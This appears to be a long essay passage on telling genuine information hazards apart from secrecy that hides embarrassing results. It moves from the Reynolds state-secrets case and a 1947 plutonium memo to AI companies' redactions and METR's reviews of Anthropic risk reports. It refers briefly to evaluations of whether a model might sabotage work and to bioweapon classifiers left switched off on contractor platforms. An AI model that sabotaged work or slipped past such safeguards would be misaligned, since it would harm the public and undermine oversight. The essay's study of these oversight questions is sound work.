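The Air Force changed its reasons for refusing to release the accident report. At first it relied on its own regulations, which kept such reports from outsiders. After a judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that the report concerned a secret mission. *Herring v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief in a later case, quotes a sworn statement by the Air Force's chief lawyer supporting the claim. He said that releasing the report would seriously hamper national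 security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He added that airmen would be less willing to admit mistakes to future investigators if their statements became public. This last concern is a respectable reason for confidentiality, but it has nothing to do with the secret equipment.

The judge offered to read the papers himself before deciding. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. The appeals court agreed with him. Fisher, a specialist in constitutional law, told the US Senate in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the appeals court had warned it would be a small step from accepting the government's claim to letting officials withhold records merely because they were embarrassing.

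In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. The justices wrote that judges could not leave control over evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". But they accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report or asking a lower court to read it. They thought a "reasonable danger" that the report mentioned the secret equipment was enough. They also thought the widows had little need for the report, because the government had offered to let them question the survivors. The widows later settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award.

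In 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the government had declassified its old accident reports. She ordered the one on the crash. It contained very little about the electronic equipment, but it showed that the plane lacked modifications the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires. In his 2022 dissent in *United States v. Zubaydah*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the report had turned out to contain no state secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence".

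The families went back to court for the rest of the original award, with interest. They argued that the Air Force had committed fraud upon the court by deceiving the judges, and they lost at every stage. The district court thought the claim of secrecy had been accurate. The report called the mission an "electronics project" and revealed that the work needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. It also described the B-29's mechanical faults and their remedies, which the court thought could have helped an enemy.

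In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) upheld that decision for the appeals court on narrower grounds. To win, the families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court, and that it had deceived the court. The Secretary had written that it would be harmful to disclose "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". Aldisert concluded that "its" could reasonably refer to the whole aeroplane, as the widows' lawyers had assumed in their brief to the Supreme Court. The report discussed how the aeroplane worked, so the statement could be read as true and was not perjury. He added that, fifty years later, judges could hardly know which details would have interested a Soviet spy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal in 2006.

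The courts did not find that the Air Force had lied, and it may not have. But the Department of Justice, arguing that the widows could have won without the report, said it knew of no sign that B-29 engine fires, or the crashes they caused, had been classified at the time. If the fires were not secret, it is harder to believe that an account of one needed so much protection. The Soviet Union was also building its own copy of the B-29 by 1948.

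The most likely explanation is that the report contained a few mildly sensitive details and a lot of embarrassing material. Every official who handled the claim could honestly cite the sensitive details. A judge who spent an hour reading the report could probably have removed those details and given the widows the rest.

### A memo from 1947

Judges could give the Air Force the benefit of the doubt because nobody had produced a document in which it admitted to another motive. The US Atomic Energy Commission did admit to another motive in writing.

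Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb project, and later for the Atomic Energy Commission, which took it over, injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, partly to protect the workers who handled it. Most of the patients were apparently never told what they were getting.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a memo headed "Medical Experiments on Humans". He told colleagues to withhold any document about such experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify it as secret. He also asked them to raise the classification of three documents marked below secret, and to check that no copies had reached outsiders by mistake.

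Haywood mentioned no enemy who might use the findings and no harm to the public. But anyone who later came across one of the documents would have seen the word "secret" and presumably assumed that its release would endanger the country. By having the documents stamped "secret", Haywood could imply that they were dangerous without making a false statement.

The memo became widely known in the 1990s, when President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate the government's radiation experiments. In 1995, when nearly all the patients were dead, the committee reported that officials had kept information about human experiments secret because they feared embarrassment, legal liability and a public reaction that might damage their programmes.

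Haywood's memo proves what one official intended, but not how often others did the same, and estimates of that are rough. Gorsuch cited former officials who thought that between 50% and 90% of classified material did not deserve to be classified, but he took their figures from a campaign group's brief. Most needless secrecy is probably due to habit and caution, though Erwin Griswold suspected a worse motive. In 1971 he had argued for the government in the Supreme Court that newspapers must not publish the Pentagon Papers because publication would gravely endanger national security. In 1989, as Fisher recounts, he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat, and that officials who classify documents are mainly concerned with avoiding embarrassment.

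### OpenAI, Google and mixed reasons

The AI cases are less clear, and none of those below includes anything like Haywood's memo. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4, then its most capable model. The company left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, and how it had assembled the data and trained the model. It cited both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models.

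OpenAI was open about having a commercial reason, but it gave that reason and safety together for the whole list, as the Frontier Model Forum later did for training data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

The omissions do not seem to have hidden a bad test result. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers with the report, including examples of harmful answers from early versions. The omissions did prevent outsiders from studying why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI now publishes much more about dangerous capabilities than it did then, so the episode is better evidence of how easily the two reasons combine than of the company's behavior today.

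*On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay about unpublished safety work, summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and had to convince several members of staff that a paper should be published. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

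Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The newspaper also reported that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected developer time to fix the flaws.

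If the former researchers are right, DeepMind was holding back some safety findings to protect its reputation. That would be serious, but it would be an abuse of the appeal to danger only if the company had claimed that danger was the reason. The report does show that the temptation exists. A reviewer who can delay a paper because it would help attackers could also delay one that made Gemini look bad, and its authors might never learn which concern caused the delay.

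Current and former OpenAI staff have given conflicting accounts of how freely the company publishes research on AI risks. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher there, as saying that it publishes most of its work on the gravest risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, said that colleagues had resisted several of his attempts to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Making such work harder to publish could be a sensible precaution against an information hazard, since attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it, but it could also be a way to avoid admitting that the company doesn't know how to fix it.

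The essay suggests that most unpublished safety work stays unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, and it accepts that companies should keep some methods of defeating safeguards secret. Its best evidence that companies withhold safety information for commercial reasons comes from a different industry, self-driving cars. A 2025 study interviewed people in that industry and found that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they thought knowledge about safety gave them an advantage over competitors.

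### The documents the White House kept

Governments can also have awkward documents about AI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the US government's voluntary arrangements for testing AI models. The two sides reached an agreement in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents.

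The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold documents for several unrelated reasons, so a refusal like this is not necessarily an appeal to danger. One exemption covers properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy, another covers companies' trade secrets, and a third covers certain internal advice between officials. Only the first depends on a claim that publication would endanger the country. Officials could withhold a draft under the third even if releasing it posed no security risk.

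The exemption therefore matters more than the refusal, and it may differ from one document to the next. Documents about a testing framework may also differ greatly in how dangerous they would be to release. Publishing who tests which models and when would let voters see whether anybody is checking, and would give an attacker little help. The government has a much better reason to withhold documents that describe particular attacks testers simulate or weaknesses they have found.

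### Can secrecy make a danger look bigger?

Secrecy can also keep a false alarm from being exposed. During the Second World War the US government told the courts that Japanese Americans on the Pacific coast were signalling to enemy ships. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Communications Commission had both examined the claim and disproved it, as Fisher recounts. Justice Department lawyers knew they had to warn the Supreme Court and drafted a footnote to do so, but somebody weakened it so much that the judges could not have understood how badly the government had misled them. In 1944 the Court approved the internment of Japanese Americans, and the government publicly admitted what it had done only decades later.

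Some critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating a danger while keeping the evidence secret, though over much smaller matters and with no proof that anyone lied. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a biological attack. He based this partly on a study Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. The company described the study in general terms but withheld the details because they might help an attacker.

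Critics objected that outsiders could not check whether the study supported the forecast. They also complained that much of the early research never compared help from an AI model with help from an internet search. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing studies did not establish how much risk openly released models added beyond what people could already find. Some critics also pointed out that alarm could benefit the companies raising it, because it made their products sound powerful and might lead to rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

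Defenders reply that a warning about a weapon can't include instructions for making it. Anthropic said it had shared its findings with officials, who could question the experts. Defenders also argue that a company that expects a danger in two years has to warn governments before it can demonstrate the danger, or they will have no time to prepare. Against the charge of self-interest, they note that Amodei was inviting regulation of his own company.

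The critics had a good case on the evidence available in 2023. An experiment published in January 2024 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found no significant difference between the biological attack plans that teams made with AI models and those made with the internet alone. But the experiment tested the models of the time, whereas Amodei had made a forecast. The safeguards that companies added in 2025, and the mixed results of later studies such as the laboratory trial with 153 people, suggest that he was right about the direction but perhaps too confident about the timing.

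Kantrowitz had described this kind of argument in 1989, when Americans were debating a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The most important facts were classified, so the public heard authorities give conflicting interpretations of evidence it could not see. He proposed that the government fund cheap, open research by people with no access to the secrets. These researchers could not leak classified facts, and their results would give everyone else evidence to use in the debate.

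RAND's experiment and the later laboratory trial did much the same for biological risk. Neither needed access to Anthropic's study, and together they gave the public better evidence than more testimony could have. This remedy works only when outsiders can use the models. Outsiders depend on the company for access as well as evidence when a model hasn't been released, like Harrow's.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

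Companies sometimes publish awkward facts that they could have presented as too dangerous to reveal. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026.

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They generated about 133 million exchanges.

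The cause was a setting Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking, and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms, for instance by applying to test the models' safeguards.

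After finding the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people were testing the models. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

Anthropic could plausibly have justified saying nothing, because disclosing that contracting firms were a weak point might help an attacker target another developer with the same problem. But the company had closed its own gap about four months earlier, so most of the danger in describing it had passed, though doing so was still embarrassing. In the same report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) from "very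 low" to "low".

Anthropic may have had other reasons to be frank. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk had been in force since January, and a company that describes its own failure can present it more kindly than a journalist would. Outsiders can't read the transcripts, so they have to trust Anthropic's search, and the count would omit any dangerous exchange that Claude missed. But Anthropic did publish the number of people, the length of the gap, the cause and the poor vetting, none of which flatters it. It could find out what 50,000 people had asked only because the setting had not deleted the raw transcripts too.

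## How can outsiders tell a real hazard from an unwelcome result?

The United States now has a rule against the kind of secrecy that Colonel Haywood ordered in 1947. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs how federal officials classify information. Section 1.7 forbids them to classify anything in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

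The order stayed in force under the next two presidents, and President Nixon's 1972 order had already contained a very similar ban. So the former officials who thought that at least half of classified material should not have been secret were describing a system that already had this rule.

The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on why an official classified something. Almost any embarrassing document contains a detail that might be sensitive, as the Air Force's report on the Waycross crash did, and the official can cite that detail as his reason. Even an expert who has read the document can lose the argument. In 2011 J. William Leonard, the former head of the office that oversees the classification system, complained that the National Security Agency had classified a harmless internal document, which prosecutors then used in a case against a former employee. He said he had never seen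 a more deliberate example of improper classification. The government rejected his complaint.

Other parts of the order are easier to check because they don't depend on motive. An official must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think is wrong, and their agency must protect them from retaliation. Outsiders can't know what Harrow's chief executive was thinking when he called the test report too dangerous to publish, but they can find out whether he set a date to reconsider and whether anyone was free to challenge him.

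### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

It is much easier to judge a redaction after reading the missing text. METR, the testing organisation that began as ARC Evals, has done this for several of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026 it read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might, on its own initiative, sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied four criteria to the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version:

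- *Scope:* what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- *Justification:* does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
- *Balance:* do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- *Materiality:* does any of the missing text bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

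Materiality, or whether the removed text bears on the conclusion, is separate from the rest because a company can have an excellent reason to remove the passage that casts the most doubt on its conclusion. A reader who knows only that the reason was good would still be misled.

Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote, giving intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR accepted all five redactions, with some qualifications. One of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The missing text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

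Only one of these five gaps in the safety report hid dangerous knowledge. The report was about sabotage, however, and a report about biological weapons would presumably contain more information that could hurt strangers.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It doesn't count the redactions but calls them relatively small. Anthropic had removed details of its training data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations and the progress of its internal research. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that these reasons covered the missing material.

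METR asked for one change. Part of the argument for safety was that these models were not dramatically more capable than earlier ones, and Anthropic had removed the evidence for this. METR considered these redactions the only ones material to its assessment. At its suggestion, the final version told readers that Anthropic had given the reviewers an estimate of the increase in effective computing power for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. Readers still didn't get the estimate, but they learned what kind of evidence existed and that outsiders had seen it.

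Most of the reviews in 2026 reported few problems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact their review but redacted nothing.

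In a very different review, published in November, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, with extensive access to private data. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

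Either safety or business concerns could explain the redactions. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control would not want to help rivals go faster, and neither would someone who wants to stay ahead of them. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for a slower pace, which makes the safety motive believable, but a business motive would have led to the same redactions.

METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

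These few reviews can't show how often AI companies use redactions to hide bad results. Nearly all of them concern one company, which agreed to be reviewed by METR, and a company with something to hide would be less likely to agree. Anthropic could also veto publication of the May and October 2026 reviews. It let METR announce that the May review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared.

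### What a redaction review can miss

METR's criteria apply to text that somebody wrote and then removed, so they don't cover evidence that never entered the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found no specific redactions to comment on, because the section summarised private evidence instead of quoting it. METR saw some of that evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic should have published it.

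Anthropic's report cited a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher, and said that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through private correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The mistake seems careless rather than sinister, but a reader looking for gaps in the report would not have found it.

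An accurate summary can also mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 public report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the report it showed METR, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

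The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for stronger precautions: a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly causing much of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found that its models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The public wording was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, and counting redactions would not have revealed this.

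### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and keeping redactions to a minimum. The listed reasons for redaction are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic will disclose that each redaction exists and aim to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will have to be very general.

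The policy's list of reasons is open-ended, since they "include but are not limited to" these four. The policy also has no equivalent of section 1.7, so its redaction rules don't forbid Anthropic to remove a passage because it is embarrassing, although Anthropic states elsewhere in the policy that it intends its reports to be candid. An explicit ban would be as hard to enforce as the government's, but it would give an employee who saw a violation a specific rule to cite in a complaint.

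Employees are one of the main checks. Anthropic promises to show the complete report to at least 200 of them, and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It points out that these readers could object if the public version left out too much. The policy also lets employees report violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect those who do from retaliation. Sharing the report so widely makes a leak more likely, as the unilateralist's curse would predict, but Anthropic evidently considers that risk worth taking.

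Anthropic's policy is to show outside reviewers nearly everything. It will withhold text from them only to comply with a legal prohibition or to preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. If one company can send its most sensitive findings to an outside organisation, it is hard for other companies to argue that such findings are too dangerous for any outsider to see. The reviewers must comment on the redactions using the same four criteria that METR applied. They can't publish confidential information, but they can criticise Anthropic's conduct.

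The policy requires this review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic thinks has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. A report with a heavily redacted section on biological weapons would therefore not require a review if its models fell short of the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, can still ask for one. Anthropic decides whether a report is significantly redacted, though the trust can make that decision too.

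OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, is looser. It commits the company to publishing the scope and results of its tests when it releases a major model, but allows it to redact or summarise them where necessary, for reasons such as safety or intellectual property. The framework doesn't promise to mark each redaction or have an outsider judge them, although California law now requires some explanation of redactions in the documents the law covers. It says OpenAI will work with third-party testers "when available and feasible". OpenAI has sometimes done more than the framework requires, as when it let SecureBio publish the episode of the missing refusals, but without a commitment readers can't rely on it to do so.

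### A committee with named members

Anthropic's policy still leaves the original decision to redact with the company. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes taking part of that decision away. Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, thinks AI safety research should be open by default, with exceptions for information hazards and commercial secrets. He warns that without a procedure for granting them, these exceptions could become a cover for "selective opacity".

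Under his proposal, a committee would decide on each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. The members would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect
3. whether redaction, pooling the results or restricting access would reduce the danger
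4. which level of disclosure the committee has chosen
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

The levels of disclosure run from full publication, through redacted publication and access for vetted people, to delayed release. Any part of the form that the committee leaves blank is a reason to refuse the restriction. This reverses the burden of proof in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, where people who want to publish must show that publication is safe.

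The committee would then add an entry to a public log, giving the type of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough or that the date for reconsidering had passed. A new committee would hear the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

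At Harrow, the chief executive would have to explain in writing who might misuse the date of the test or the number of questions, and two other people would have to sign his explanation. He could probably do this for the model's answers, but he would struggle to name anyone who might misuse the biologist's advice to delay the launch. Navaie's strictest rules would apply because Harrow would be using its claims about the model to justify a release. Harrow would therefore need a standing committee that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

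The procedure has weak points. The lead researcher sits on the committee that judges her own work. A restriction continues past its reconsideration date until somebody acts to end it. Publishing the members' names makes them answerable, but it also lets an attacker learn who has seen a dangerous biological result, which is a knowing-too-much hazard. If Harrow logged restrictions only after alarming tests, the log would be a signaling hazard, because each entry would reveal that a test had been alarming.

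It is only a proposal so far. Navaie tested his wider code by having people score eight published papers against it, and their scores mostly agreed. That shows readers can apply the scoring scheme consistently, but it doesn't test whether a committee would stand up to a chief executive who wanted to launch.

### Should the public see the evidence or only the verdict?

Navaie's committee and METR's reviewers both ask the public to trust somebody who has seen the secret material. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this is not enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but would not have to trust their judgment on difficult questions.

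She starts from the premise that the study of whether people might lose control of AI is very immature. Companies make claims about it that are too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring the danger. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants largely agree on what accounts should contain. When experts don't agree on what would count as safe, an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on personal judgment, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether that judgment was sound.

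Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies would learn how their rivals manage risks in enough detail to try the same methods. For social and legal reasons, they can't easily learn this in private. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. The public could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

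People who think trusted reviewers are enough can reasonably point to American bank examiners, who inspect banks from the inside. Regulators keep the examiners' reports confidential, partly because news of a poor rating could start a run and ruin a bank that might have recovered. Depositors accept this without reading the evidence. A good reviewer also sees more than the public could, and a company may be franker with somebody who won't publish everything. Harrow might well do more good by showing a reviewer the full report than by giving the public a heavily censored one.

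But bank regulators can order a bank to change its behaviour or close it, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. Secrecy is easier to accept when the person who knows the secret can act on it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators working inside a company take serious unresolved concerns to its board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter.

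Charnock and colleagues propose rules for evaluators' reports that would distinguish fairly well between withholding hazardous information and withholding an unwelcome result. The developer would see a report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable, and would state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. However, they also mention redaction as one way to manage the reputational and legal risks of whatever evaluators uncover. A company could easily read that as permission to redact unfavourable findings.

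The November assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks after Cotra's essay, shows how hard her standard is to meet. She accepted that perfect transparency was impossible, partly because companies would redact intellectual property. But the first benefit she describes depends on competitors learning from the evidence, and Anthropic said it removed evidence because competitors might find it useful. Describing how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly help rivals be safer, while describing how it uses them to speed up research would mostly help rivals be faster. When one document does both, someone has to decide which effect is larger, and outsiders can't check that decision.

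Cotra has the better argument when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another scientist might have read it differently, but the redactions keep the public from finding out. If the withheld evidence had been a working method for making a weapon, two or three qualified reviewers would have been enough, and public review would have added very little. Cotra was writing about the loss of control over AI, and her argument doesn't require anyone to publish instructions for making weapons.

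### Four questions for Harrow

Suppose Harrow announces that its biological test report is too dangerous to publish. These proposals and reviews suggest some questions that a journalist, a legislator or a worried customer could ask to help decide whether to believe it, without seeing anything dangerous.

**Would Harrow withhold a favourable result of the same kind?** Companies like to publish good results. If half of a company's tests turn out badly, and it withholds 70% of the bad results and 10% of the good ones, then out of 100 tests it withholds 35 bad results and 5 good ones. A reader who knows that a result was withheld can therefore be 87.5% sure that it was bad. If the company withheld the same share of both, neither the public nor an attacker could infer anything from its silence.

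A fair comparison has to account for the fact that a model's correct answers about weapons are more dangerous than its wrong ones. But the pass mark, the number of questions and the hours testers spent reveal about as much after a good result as after a bad one. A customer could look up Harrow's report on its previous model. If Harrow included the human experts' scores in that report but left them out of this one, it should explain what has changed.

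Outsiders can ask whether Harrow could release a less detailed version. The company could say that experts tested the model without safeguards and thought it would significantly help a novice, and that Harrow has delayed the launch. This would still be an idea hazard, but a small one now that larger companies have published similar statements. If Harrow says that even this is too dangerous, it is claiming to know something far more unusual than that its model is good at biology.

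A short version can mislead, as "not yet by a factor of 2" did. So Harrow should ask somebody who has read both versions whether they lead to the same conclusion, and publish the answer. The reviewer could answer in one sentence without helping an attacker.

For each passage it removes, Harrow should say who would be harmed by publishing it. An outsider can test the answer by imagining that one danger is gone. Harrow would probably keep its description of how it trained the model if no competitor would ever read the report, so the harm from publishing that description is to Harrow. It should remove the model's answers even if every competitor had already read the report, because a stranger could still use them. Harrow may be entitled to protect its trade secrets, but it should say when that is its reason for removing a passage.

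**When does the restriction end?** A restriction on describing a gap in the safeguards could end once Harrow repairs it, and one on a method of improving the model's performance could end once other developers publish something similar. A dangerous answer may never become safe to publish. The government's order generally requires an end date within 25 years but makes an exception for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. If Harrow can't name any date or event that would let it publish the biologist's advice to delay the launch, it is giving her advice the same exception.

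One bad answer doesn't prove bad faith. A small company may have set no end date because nobody thought of it, and a cautious one may withhold harmless details from good and bad reports alike. Several bad answers together are stronger evidence. If Harrow publishes its good scores in full, refuses even a summary of its bad ones, won't say who would be harmed and sets no end date, outsiders can reasonably conclude that it is protecting itself, though they still won't know what the report contains.

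### A test that was too easy, or never happened

Harrow could answer all four questions perfectly after running a useless test. It could ask the model ten easy biology questions that no attacker would need answered, find that it got several wrong, and publish everything, leaving no redactions to examine. Only a reader who knew how to test a model properly would notice that the test could not have revealed what the model could do.

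A test that Harrow never ran is even harder to detect, because the questions all assume that somebody at the company has a result. METR's criteria apply only when a passage is missing, and Navaie's committee meets only when somebody wants to restrict something. Harrow can truthfully say that it has no evidence of its model helping anyone make a weapon, and it has nothing to hand over to a court or a reviewer.

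Outsiders would have to ask about the testing itself. Harrow could publish a list of the dangers it considered, with the date and hours of each test, and leave a blank beside any danger it didn't test for. The list would be safe to publish because it would contain no results. It would also let readers compare companies. If five rivals had each spent weeks testing for biological dangers and Harrow had spent no time on them, somebody would ask why.

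Harrow could still leave a danger off the list by saying that nobody had thought of it, and an annual audit might not catch this. Charnock and colleagues report that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, and may have no grounds to object if neither the law nor the company's own safety plan called for the relevant test. An evaluator based at Harrow's offices would have a better chance of catching it, because she could talk informally with the staff. The only sign that this model should be tested is a suspicion one biologist formed while watching a lab assistant at work, and outsiders will learn of it only if the biologist tells them.
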